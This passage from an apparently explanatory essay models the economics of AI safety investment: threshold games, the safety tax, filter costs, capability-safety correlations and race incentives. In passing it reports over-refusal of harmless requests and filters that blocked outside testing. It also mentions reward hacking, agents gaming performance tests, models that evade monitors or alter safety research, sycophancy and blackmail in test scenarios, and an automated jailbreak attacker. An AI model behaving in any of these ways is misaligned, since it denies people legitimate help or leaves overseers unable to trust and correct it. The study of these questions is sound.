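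Developers can add safeguards before they know whether they need them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Systems far beyond human ability

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems whose work people can still check, though sometimes with effort. A sceptic can object that no known safety work would raise the threshold for systems far beyond human ability, because people could not judge whether such a system's work was sound, and the system might recognise every test and get past any monitor less capable than itself. Suppose that in the opening example each safeguard stops nine catastrophes in ten up to level 6 and none at level 7. More safeguards of the same kind would make levels 5 and 6 safer, but the chance of catastrophe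 at level 7 would still be 1 in 10.

Anthropic acknowledges that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking (collecting rewards without doing the task) become harder as models advance. METR's confidence in monitoring is based on today's models needing to reason in words, and future models may not need to.

The usual reply is that safety work can raise the threshold step by step, if each generation of models is trustworthy enough to help people study and monitor the next. The monitors then become more capable along with the systems they monitor. AI already does some of this work. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further incidents, an automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, which were too many for any team of people to read. An earlier, more hurried search that also relied on AI had missed a set of records containing the fourth incident.

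Nobody can settle the matter directly until such systems exist. The reply describes a way the threshold could keep rising, but it also makes the danger from internal use more important than it first appears. If a model altered the results of safety research, a scenario described in Anthropic's risk update, developers might wrongly believe they had raised the threshold and build the next system on that belief.

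## What happens to a threshold game when the players can move the threshold?

When players can pay to raise a danger threshold, they can avoid catastrophe either by limiting their activity or by buying safety, and each would rather leave both to the others. In the two-player game from earlier, each player earns 1 per unit of activity, up to 10 units, and both lose 14 if their total activity exceeds the threshold of 8. Suppose either player can also buy safety, where each unit costs the buyer 1 and raises the threshold by 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a unit of safety costs or achieves in AI development.

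### Why nobody buys safety

Suppose two players invest in safety first, see the new threshold, and then split the room below it equally. With no safety, the threshold is 8, and each player chooses 4 and earns 4. One unit of safety raises the threshold to 9.5, so each player can choose 4.75. That unit adds 1.5 to their combined earnings but takes 1 from the player who invests in it. The investor gets back only 0.75, so neither player invests.

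Both players would be better off if they raised the threshold. Eight units of investment would raise it to 20, high enough for both to go to 10. If each contributed four, each would end with 6 instead of 4. Without that investment, they solve their original problem of avoiding the catastrophe but miss out on a third of what they could have earned.

With n players, the buyer's return on a unit falls to 1.5/n, or 0.15 if there are ten. Better safety technology may not be enough to fix this, because a unit is worth buying for a single player only if it raises the threshold by more than n, even though the group benefits from any unit that raises it by more than 1.

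The result depends on how the players share the new room. If each kept the room it created, a unit would return 1.5 to its buyer, and each player would buy four. They would also buy all eight units between them if they had to commit to their safety and activity at the same time, because neither could expand into room the other had created. Economists call it a hold-up problem when a player won't invest because it expects others to take much of the return afterwards.

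### Safety as insurance against a failure to coordinate

So far the players have been confident of reaching the safe equilibrium, but the original game also has a disastrous one, in which both go to 10. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the disastrous equilibrium, because a player whose rival goes to 10 can now avert the catastrophe by stopping altogether, for a payoff of 0 instead of minus 4.

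Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 costs 1.33. A player who was sure that both would otherwise choose 4 wouldn't pay this, because it would end with 5 − 1.33 = 3.67 instead of 4. But if it thought there was more than about a 4% chance of both going to 10, and expected an equal split once the threshold had risen, it would do better to pay the whole cost itself.

This insurance is incomplete because the new game resembles chicken, in which each player wants to keep going while the other stops. If each player goes to 10 with probability 5/7 and otherwise stops, neither can gain by changing that probability, and catastrophe follows about half the time.

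A reputation for recklessness also becomes valuable. If one player will go to 10 whatever happens, it can't use any more room, so each additional unit of safety returns the full 1.5 to the other, careful player. The careful player therefore does best by investing in all eight units, and ends with 2 while the reckless player ends with 10.

With more players, buying this insurance alone soon stops being worthwhile. Take five players and a threshold of 20, which still allows 4 each. A single player could stop the other four from causing a catastrophe only by raising the threshold to 40, which would reduce its own payoff by 13.33. Even if all five then split the 40 equally, that player would end with 8 − 13.33 = −5.33, which is worse than the −4 it would get from the catastrophe.

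### When the threshold is uncertain

In the uncertain version of the game, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 16, and both players choose 10 units of activity. If they spend 2.67 on safety, the whole range shifts up by 4, to between 4 and 20. An extra unit of activity still gains a player 1 and, once the total has passed 4, adds only 0.875 to that player's expected loss, so both players choose 10 again. Their total of 20 reaches the top of the new range, so catastrophe is still certain.

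Any further safety helps, because neither player can go above 10. Each extra unit lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points, which is worth 1.31 to each player and costs the buyer 1. A total of 13.33 units would remove the risk, and if the players split the cost, each would end with 3.33.

However, a player buying alone would not break even until it had bought 11.2 units, more than the 10 it can earn from activity. If players can't spend more than they can earn, neither will start buying alone, but each will pay half if it expects the other to do the same. This is again a coordination game, now over safety instead of restraint.

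This way out depends on the cap on activity. Without a cap, the players would increase their activity until they used up any margin that safety created. AI capability has no obvious cap, so the case in which safety changes nothing may be more relevant.

Research can also narrow the range instead of shifting it, and a narrow enough range makes restraint an equilibrium again. Players may have some incentive to look for such information. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players in an experiment acquire private signals about an uncertain threshold, which raised provision of the shared good by 12 percentage points. Provision rose by another 11 points when each player could see whether the other had acquired a signal, mainly in cases where both had.

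### Whose safety counts

The example adds the two players' safety together, but other rules are possible. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two. Under the weakest-link rule, a group gets only as much of a shared good as its least generous member provides, while under the best-shot rule it gets as much as its most generous member provides.

In AI, the sum rule may suit defences such as repairs to widely used software, since anyone can contribute and everyone benefits. The weakest-link rule fits a world where several developers have equally dangerous systems and one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. If one developer pulls far ahead, only that developer's safety may matter. Armstrong and colleagues built a well-known race model on this last rule, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.

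To compare the rules, suppose that if each player adds one unit of safety, the threshold rises by 3 in total under every rule, and that the players share the room equally.

| Whose safety counts | Return to the buyer of one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' (the sum) | 0.75 | Nobody buys |
| The less safe player's | 1.5 if the other has already bought more, otherwise 0 | Both buy the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 4 |
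| The eventual winner's, with even odds | 0.75 on average | Nobody buys |

Under the winner rule, a unit of safety counts only if the player who buys it wins. The return on it is even lower if buying safety also slows that player down and winning is valuable in itself.

The weakest-link rule is the most favourable of the three for these players. Neither can free-ride (benefit from the other's safety without paying), because its own neglect would cancel what the other had bought. The players could still get stuck at zero, each waiting for the other. But if one publicly buys four units first, the other does best to match it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn. Free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts.

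This advantage is fragile when players differ. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, analyses the same rules for people who maintain a computer system together. When their efforts add up, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level for everyone. If safety cost one player in the example 2 per unit instead of 1, that player would buy none, and the other player's safety would be useless. With more players, it is more likely that at least one would buy none.

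Varian also found that the appropriate kind of liability depends on the rule. When efforts add up, it is enough to hold whoever can prevent failure most cheaply liable for the harm to others. Under the weakest-link rule, people should pay only if they fell short of a set standard of care. Both remedies assume that someone can still pay after the failure, but no one could after a large enough catastrophe.

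### Which conclusions still hold

Barrett wrote that when countries know the threshold and have enough to lose, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Three features of a fixed threshold make this possible, and a movable threshold can lack all of them.

A threshold fixed at 8 gives the players a stable target, and they only have to agree on how to divide it. If they can buy safety, the safe total could be anything from 8 to 20. Once someone has bought safety, the players also lose their reason to keep a promise to stop at 8, because both can see that going further is harmless. They therefore have to agree on activity and safety together, and revise the limit whenever the safeguards change.

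A public good benefits everyone, including those who didn't contribute to it. When the threshold is fixed, the players need only one public good, which is restraint, and if they also know where the threshold is, neither gains by cheating. When they can move the threshold, they also need safety, and they can provide one without the other. In the first version of the example, both players show perfect restraint but neither invests in safety. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that they are cooperating well.

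Countries may lie about their emissions, but none of them gains by misreporting the climate threshold, because none privately controls where an ice sheet tips. An AI developer knows more than its rivals about its own safeguards and may gain by hiding them. Suppose one player secretly buys four units of safety, which raises the threshold to 14. The other still believes the threshold is 8 and chooses 4. The first player can then safely choose 10, and ends with 6 after subtracting the four units it spent on safety.

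If the threshold were sharp and known, it would be foolish for a player to exaggerate its safety investment, because relying on safety that didn't exist would bring the catastrophe on the liar too. Exaggerating can benefit the liar when the threshold is very uncertain. If the range of possible values is 32 wide, a player who claims one unit that it never bought saves 1. The missing unit makes catastrophe about 5 percentage points more likely, which lowers each player's expected payoff by 0.66, so the liar gains 0.34 overall and the honest player loses 0.66.

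Several other conclusions still hold:

- Once the players have bought their safety and everyone can see the new threshold, the rest is the familiar fixed game. If the loss is large enough, staying below the threshold is an equilibrium.
- Too much uncertainty about the threshold still destroys the incentive for restraint, even if safety has shifted the whole range upwards.
- Uncertainty about the size of the loss still makes no difference to players who care only about average payoffs.
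- The players may still end up in a catastrophe that both wanted to avoid. Even when one of them could prevent it alone, each may count on the other to give way. In the example, only a threshold of 20, which lets both go to 10 safely, rules this out.

### Economic models of regime shifts

Economists have long studied a related problem in lakes, fisheries and the climate, where human activity can trigger a large and lasting change, called a regime shift. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) review this work in *The Economics of Tipping Points*. Many of the models use a hazard, the rate at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years. A planner who would otherwise discount future benefits at 3% a year should discount them at 5%, because those benefits may never arrive.

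The best policy depends heavily on whether people's actions affect the hazard. Li and colleagues compare a constant hazard to the risk of an asteroid that nobody can deflect. Since caution wouldn't help, people may as well consume more while they can. In a fishery model by Polasky and colleagues, a constant hazard likewise gives no reason for extra caution. But if the risk of a damaging shift rises as the fish stock shrinks, it is best to catch less and keep the stock higher. Later studies found exceptions, partly because people also want to keep their consumption steady over time.

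A hazard that depends on players' conduct is different from a movable threshold, although economists call both endogenous. Conduct usually changes the hazard by changing how close the system is to a fixed threshold. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) models countries that can join or leave a climate coalition. The hazard is zero below a certain temperature and rises in proportion to the excess above it. Countries' emissions determine the temperature, but no country can change where the hazard begins or how steeply it rises.

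In their model, the threat of tipping makes stable coalitions smaller. Miller and Nkuiya, whose work Li and colleagues also review, found that such a threat could make coalitions larger when countries share a natural resource. So even when nobody can move the threshold, economists don't agree on whether the threat of crossing it helps cooperation.

In other models, players' behaviour changes a different part of the game. In *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* (2023), it changes the probability that a group that fails will lose everything, while the number of cooperators a group needs to succeed stays the same.

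Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, comes closer to the two-player game. His players draw water from a shared reservoir that salt water will ruin if they take too much. They don't know how much is too much, but they do know that their current use is safe. If that use is valuable enough, staying there is an equilibrium. If it isn't, they can increase their use once, usually by more than would be best for the group, because each keeps its own gain while all share the risk. If the reservoir survives, they stay at the new level. (Draining it immediately is always an equilibrium too.)

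Uncertainty is less damaging here than in Barrett's model, because experience rules out some of the possible thresholds. In the uncertain two-player game, suppose the players have already reached a total of 8 without a catastrophe. The threshold must lie between 8 and 16. One more unit of activity would carry a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is 1.75 and the gain is only 1, so if both players are at 4, both prefer to stay there.

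However, Diekert assumes that the threshold is the same in every period. If it can fall, as it may when an AI model gets better tools, a level that was safe before may become dangerous. A model's good safety record with one set of safeguards is also weak evidence of how safe it is without them.

The closest economic work to a movable threshold is on resilience, an ecosystem's capacity to withstand a disturbance and recover. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler proposed treating resilience as a stock of capital, like machinery. Its price would reflect how much one more unit raises the expected value of future benefits by making a regime shift less likely. Li and colleagues describe a study of the Argentine hake fishery that found resilience had little value when fish were either very scarce or very plentiful. The value of safety is also uneven in the uncertain game, where the first 2.67 units brought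 no benefit and the next ones were worth more than they cost.

A model by Crépin and Nævdal shows how a player could buy such resilience. Pollution at level x puts an ecosystem under stress s, which changes over time according to

ds/dt = αx − γs

Here α sets how quickly pollution adds stress, and γ is the ecosystem's capacity to absorb that stress. If pollution stays constant at x, stress levels off at αx/γ. If the ecosystem collapses once stress passes some limit, doubling γ doubles the pollution it can bear. Crépin and Nævdal treat γ as given. If players could pay to raise γ, they could move the pollution threshold, and they would face the same question of who pays.

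AI researchers have described a movable threshold in words. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the capability it has reached stays below its "safety range", the capability it can handle safely. Safety research extends this range. Some recent formal models let the threshold or the level of safety improve over time but give the players no control over how fast. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the safety threshold rises at a constant rate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the rate of safety learning as given and suggests, as a natural extension, letting players choose how much to invest in safety.

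## Do safety and capability compete or support each other?

Safety and capability compete when they draw on the same computing power, staff or time. They are complements when more of one raises the return to the other. Safety can raise the return to capability because customers may not hand important work to a powerful model they don't trust. Capability can also help safety because a better model can find flaws that people miss.

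Safety and capability can compete and support each other at the same time. Suppose a developer divides ten units of compute between capability and safety, and its earnings are the two amounts multiplied together.

| Capability | Safety | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |

Safety and capability compete because each unit of compute used for one is unavailable for the other. But they are also complements, because a unit of capability earns 2 when there are two units of safety and 5 when there are five. A developer that cares only about earnings will split ten units of compute evenly. If outsiders want seven units of safety because a catastrophe would hurt them too, the developer will provide the first five out of self-interest, and the conflict is over the last two.

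Capability can also work against safety directly if more capable systems are harder to make safe. More compute might then not improve safety, even if the developer split it between safety and capability in the same proportions as before.

### A model of the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model that includes the competition for compute and this direct effect. Each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

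- performance = B × (performance compute)^β
- safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

A and B set how productive the player's compute is, while α (alpha) and β (beta) set how quickly safety and performance grow with it. The last parameter, θ (theta), sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1.5, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about 1.5% unless the player puts more compute into safety. Jensen and colleagues treat θ as the size of the safety tax, the resources needed to make a system safe. θ can be zero or negative, for example if buyers think a self-driving car performs well only when it is safe.

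Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A player with a safety of 9 has nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance, of not causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, each player can cause a disaster independently, so the chance that two such players both avoid causing one is 81%. In the other version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and if there is one, nobody gets the prize and each player loses an amount d. In the main version, a player's expected payoff is therefore

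σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

where σ is the probability of avoiding disaster, q is the player's chance of winning, r is the price of compute and X is how much the player buys.

Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). The table shows this effect when α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute would double performance.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in safety if both kinds of compute double | × 1.19 | × 0.84 |
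| Resulting chance of avoiding disaster, starting from 90% | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Safety compute needed to keep safety constant if performance compute doubles | × 1.41 | × 2.83 |
| Change in the danger threshold if only safety compute doubles | × 2 | × 1.26 |

The last row is an addition to the model. If people insist on some minimum level of safety, the danger threshold is the performance at which safety falls to that minimum. Safety spending raises this threshold, but by much less when θ is high.

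The model's main result is that, when the players are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Players buy less compute when its price rises. If they halved their purchases of both kinds, safety would rise by 19% when θ is 1.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 0.5. A tax on AI chips could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, whose value nobody knows.

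The effect of subsidising one player is also hard to predict. A small subsidy can lower safety for the same reason that cheaper compute in general can. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%, because the rivals can barely compete and the favoured player can put its cheap compute into safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the favoured player would have a reason to keep spending on performance.

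Jensen and colleagues also asked which player to subsidise when one player turns compute into performance more efficiently than the other. When any player can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the less efficient player is better, because a wider gap would push it to cut safety to keep up. When θ is high enough, subsidising the more efficient player is better because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. In their example, though, no subsidy was safest at the highest values of θ.

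Subsidising the player who is more worried about safety can backfire. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping that player is better when one player thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, but it may not be when the difference is smaller. When the players disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the less worried one. The subsidy eases the pressure on that player to cut safety, and the more worried player won't cut safety as much in response.

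Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically rather than proving them, because the model is too complicated to solve with algebra. For each of many combinations of parameters, a computer adjusted each player's choices until nobody could gain by changing their own. The researchers accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They also acknowledge that far less is known about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does.

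### What alignment training costs

In the model, safety work takes compute away from performance but doesn't damage the performance a player has already gained, whereas real alignment training sometimes does. Machine learning researchers usually mean this damage by "safety tax". For example, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This quantity differs from θ, so measurements of one can't simply be used for the other.

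Training on human feedback is an early example of alignment work with both benefits and drawbacks. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. This makes models more likely to do what users want, and it helped turn programs that merely continued a text into useful assistants. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

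Safety training can cause a large loss of capability in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the experiments of *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason made them less safe. Further training on examples of refusals restored their safety but cut the reasoning accuracy of two models by about 15 points each. The first step resembles a positive θ, since better performance came with less safety. In the second step, safety training reduced capability, an effect that Jensen and colleagues leave out.

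Later work suggests that much of this damage depends on the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of it to training a model to imitate whole answers that it would not have written itself. This changes how the model reasons in general, although only a few words in each answer matter for safety. The paper proposes having the model write its own answers and concentrating the training on those few words. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning.

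Developers can also add examples of good AI behaviour to the large body of text from which a model first learns. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), this improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a trade-off is unavoidable.

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful because it refuses too much. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models and found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on questions about culture in 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. Model size did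 not predict this gap, but the gap widened with each later stage of training in two model families.

All these experiments measure fairly ordinary safety, such as refusing harmful requests. They provide little evidence on what developers would have to give up to keep control of a system far more capable than today's.

### What filters cost, and what they make possible

Filters that screen requests and answers now need much less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version increased compute by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, the extra compute and refusals made the first version less practical. The newer version adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

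Most of the saving came from checking in stages. A test that takes very little compute screens every exchange, and a second test that takes more compute checks only those that look suspicious. The first test uses the model's internal activity, which often indicates that a request is harmful before the model has written an answer. In effect, the filter reuses work the model has already done to understand the request, so this is also a small example of capability helping safety.

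Filters can also raise the return to capability. Anthropic had made wider access to its Mythos-class models conditional on good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The filters therefore allowed it to sell Claude Fable 5 to the public, at twice the price of its Opus models. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model restricted, the filters opened a much larger market for a capability it already had.

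But the filters also made the product less useful. Anthropic reported at launch that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some users were affected much more, because the company sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. Narrower filters would have taken longer to build, so the safety tax was either a later release or a less useful product.

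The filters also hindered outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

### Does a more capable model become safer anyway?

If safety improved automatically with capability, it would need little separate investment. Results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, seem to suggest that it does. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a set of capability tests into one score and checked how closely safety test scores followed it across dozens of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two rank models identically, and −1 means that the rankings are reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Higher scores on every test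 in the table mean safer behaviour.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |

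More capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge and factual accuracy, but they tended to flatter users more and behaved worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that as models become more capable, they may get better at knowing what is right without becoming more likely to do it. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case.

Desai and colleagues found a similar mixture in newer models. Scores on some tests of ethics and bias closely followed capability, while scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour got worse as capability rose. One popular bias test, for example, states only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

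The evidence is also mixed for AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. More knowledgeable models tended to be better at completing ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The sample is small and the models are now old, but the results suggest that an agent that does its job well may not behave safely.

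Correlations between models do not establish what caused the differences. A company with more compute may also do more safety training, so some of the apparent benefit of capability may come from that training. Most of these tests also do not measure how much harm a model could do. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, people may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help with tasks that GPT-2 cannot, such as designing weapons.

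These results also make it harder to tell whether a developer is investing in safety, because it could raise many of its safety scores just by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety. Some tests have simpler flaws. On the headline measure of one test that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models with valid results.

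Capability may help more when developers deliberately use it for safety work. AI reviews records of past incidents and now also runs some pre-release tests. Anthropic used an automated alignment assessment for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to trick a model into helping with a hacking task, and could start again whenever the model blocked it. People could not run such tests as often or as cheaply.

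If better AI made safety research more efficient, the same amount of compute would produce more safety, which would appear as a higher A or a lower θ in the model of Jensen and colleagues. If the improvement were large enough, building more capable systems could raise the danger threshold faster than capabilities rose toward it. But this depends on developers spending the compute on safety research, and on the AI doing that research being trustworthy.

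### How far customers pay for safety

A common argument is that companies will make AI safe because customers want products that work reliably. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines this argument with a model in which one AI provider serves several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, and they bargain over the price of access to the AI.

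Tsoy found that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That is a gain for the agency, but partly a loss for the others. Competition can therefore favour safety when accidents hurt the company that causes them. (It can also reduce the total amount of safety, because tougher competition leaves firms with less profit to protect.)

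The provider may invest too little in safety. Suppose a round of safety training would cost it 1 and save five agencies 0.3 each. The training is worth 1.5 to the agencies in total, but if the provider can bargain for only half of that, it gets back 0.75, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't pay for the training. The same shortfall occurs in the two-player game, where the player that invests in safety shares the added room before the danger threshold with its rival.

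In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety never reduces safety investment as long as companies stay in the market. But if the minimum is too strict, companies may give up using AI or the provider may leave. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, which favors the market argument more than some experiments on reasoning models justify.

More importantly, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The firms in his model invest in safety because they bear the losses from their own accidents. A traveller who gets bad advice can complain or go elsewhere, but someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company whose AI made it possible.

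*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to something like gaming a performance test. Market prices discourage this to some extent. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. An agent that puts some value on its firm's profits then has more reason to do that work.

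However, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Someone deciding whether to invest in more AI treats this risk as given, because one firm barely affects it. In the basic version of the model, companies can therefore build too much AI capacity, and people would be better off if all of them cut it slightly. (With two industries the result can be the reverse, since expanding AI in one may change prices so that agents in the other behave better.)

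Pinter also lets firms pay to check what their agents are doing. If all firms check more but keep the same AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Shifting a little spending from capacity to checking can make people better off, but only if firms do it together. So even when some safety spending pays for itself, the market may leave firms with too much capability relative to safety.

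When people other than the developer would bear most of the harm, a partial improvement in safety can make matters worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 and benefit nobody else, while a catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and everyone else 900. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but the release is worthwhile overall only if the chance is below 1%. At 15%, the developer doesn't release the system, and nobody loses anything. If safety work reduces the chance to 5%, the developer releases it and gains 5 on average, while everyone else loses 45.

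### How much usefulness developers will give up

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes two ways to make a developer safer when it will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Researchers can find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade or force the developer to accept a greater loss, which the essay calls a larger safety budget.

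Suppose a developer will use at most 5% of its compute for filters. It would reject Anthropic's first version, which needs 23.7%, and adopt the newer one, which needs about 1%. Here, reducing the compute a safeguard needs would improve safety more than strengthening one that exceeds the limit. The developer might then use the remaining 4% for other safety measures or for more capability.

A larger safety budget can sometimes increase the overall danger. For example, a developer might weigh every danger correctly but hurry because a less careful rival is a year behind. If outsiders pushed it to spend more on safety, the delay could add more danger from the rival than the spending removed from the developer's own systems. The case for a larger budget is stronger when the developer underestimates the risk or doesn't bear enough of the harm.

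Capability can also increase investment in safety. A developer already making fast progress may gain little from going slightly faster, so it loses less by moving some effort to safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice than it sounds, because new techniques spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. A developer's lead may therefore be short-lived, which would limit the time it can spend on safety.

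The essay mainly warns that developers often don't choose the safeguards that provide the most safety for their cost. A company that acts because of pressure from its employees, the public or a regulator will tend to choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which could be a visible measure that does little to reduce the danger. A legal limit on the total risk a company may create would avoid this in theory, but the essay argues that governments are unlikely to adopt one that works, partly because companies' risk assessments will probably be inaccurate.

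Those who want more safety may do better to ask for specific measures that are easy to explain and check, even if others would be more efficient. Redwood Research gives this as one reason for its interest in AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Outsiders can test these controls more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned, so the controls depend less on the developer's sincerity.

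## Why would racing developers invest too little in safety?

Developers may invest too little in safety for any of three reasons, each sufficient on its own: much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others, careful work may keep them from winning the prize for being first, and rivals can use their safety findings without paying for them.

Suppose three developers are racing, and one of them could spend 2 on a safety project that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The catastrophe would cost each developer 100 and everyone else combined 700. The project is worth 10 in total but only 1 to the developer paying for it, so the developer turns it down.

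Now suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm it causes, so the project is worth the full 10 to the developer. But the project would delay the developer and lower its chance of winning a prize of 500 by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 10. With the cost of 2, the total is 12, so the developer still turns the project down. Society doesn't lose the prize, because a rival wins it instead.

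Sharing safety findings can also lead developers to invest too little, even if accidents harm no outsiders and the race has no prize. Suppose one of three developers can spend 5 on a technique that would save each of them 3 in accidents that hurt only the developer that has them. If the others can copy the technique, the three save 9 in total, but the developer that paid 5 saves only 3.

The causes of underinvestment also call for different remedies. Liability can make a developer take account of harm to others, but it doesn't remove the prize for winning the race. A rule that slows every developer equally keeps a careful one from falling behind. Subsidies or joint funding can pay for safety research that everyone will use.

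### Harm that falls on others

In Barrett's treaty model, a larger catastrophe helps cooperation because a country that falls short brings the loss on itself. This incentive can disappear in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models players who choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. A catastrophe hurts every player, whoever causes it. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting a rival do so, and a larger catastrophe doesn't make anyone wait longer.

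The disastrous equilibrium of the two-player game is similar, since it would exist whether the loss was 14 or 14,000.

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever deploys first. If one player's system would be safer, the size of the loss matters again, but as a reason for the safer player to hurry. Rivals who each believe their own system is the safest could therefore all speed up.

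The usual remedy for harm to others is liability. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calculates how much liability a single developer should bear. The right amount can be less than the full harm, because the developer also collects only part of the benefit. If customers gain twice as much from a safe product as the developer does, the developer receives a third of the total benefit. It will then make the right choice about when to release if it pays for a third of the total harm. Like the forms of liability that Varian describes, this works only if the developer could afford to pay.

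Reputation may help as well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable safety investment for many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. Tsoy's travel agencies, for example, lose customers when their chatbot gives bad advice. But the paper argues that AI companies neglect research into rare, extreme risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are anecdotes, but the argument is plausible because customers can't learn about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe from experience, as they can about a chatbot's bad advice.

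### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

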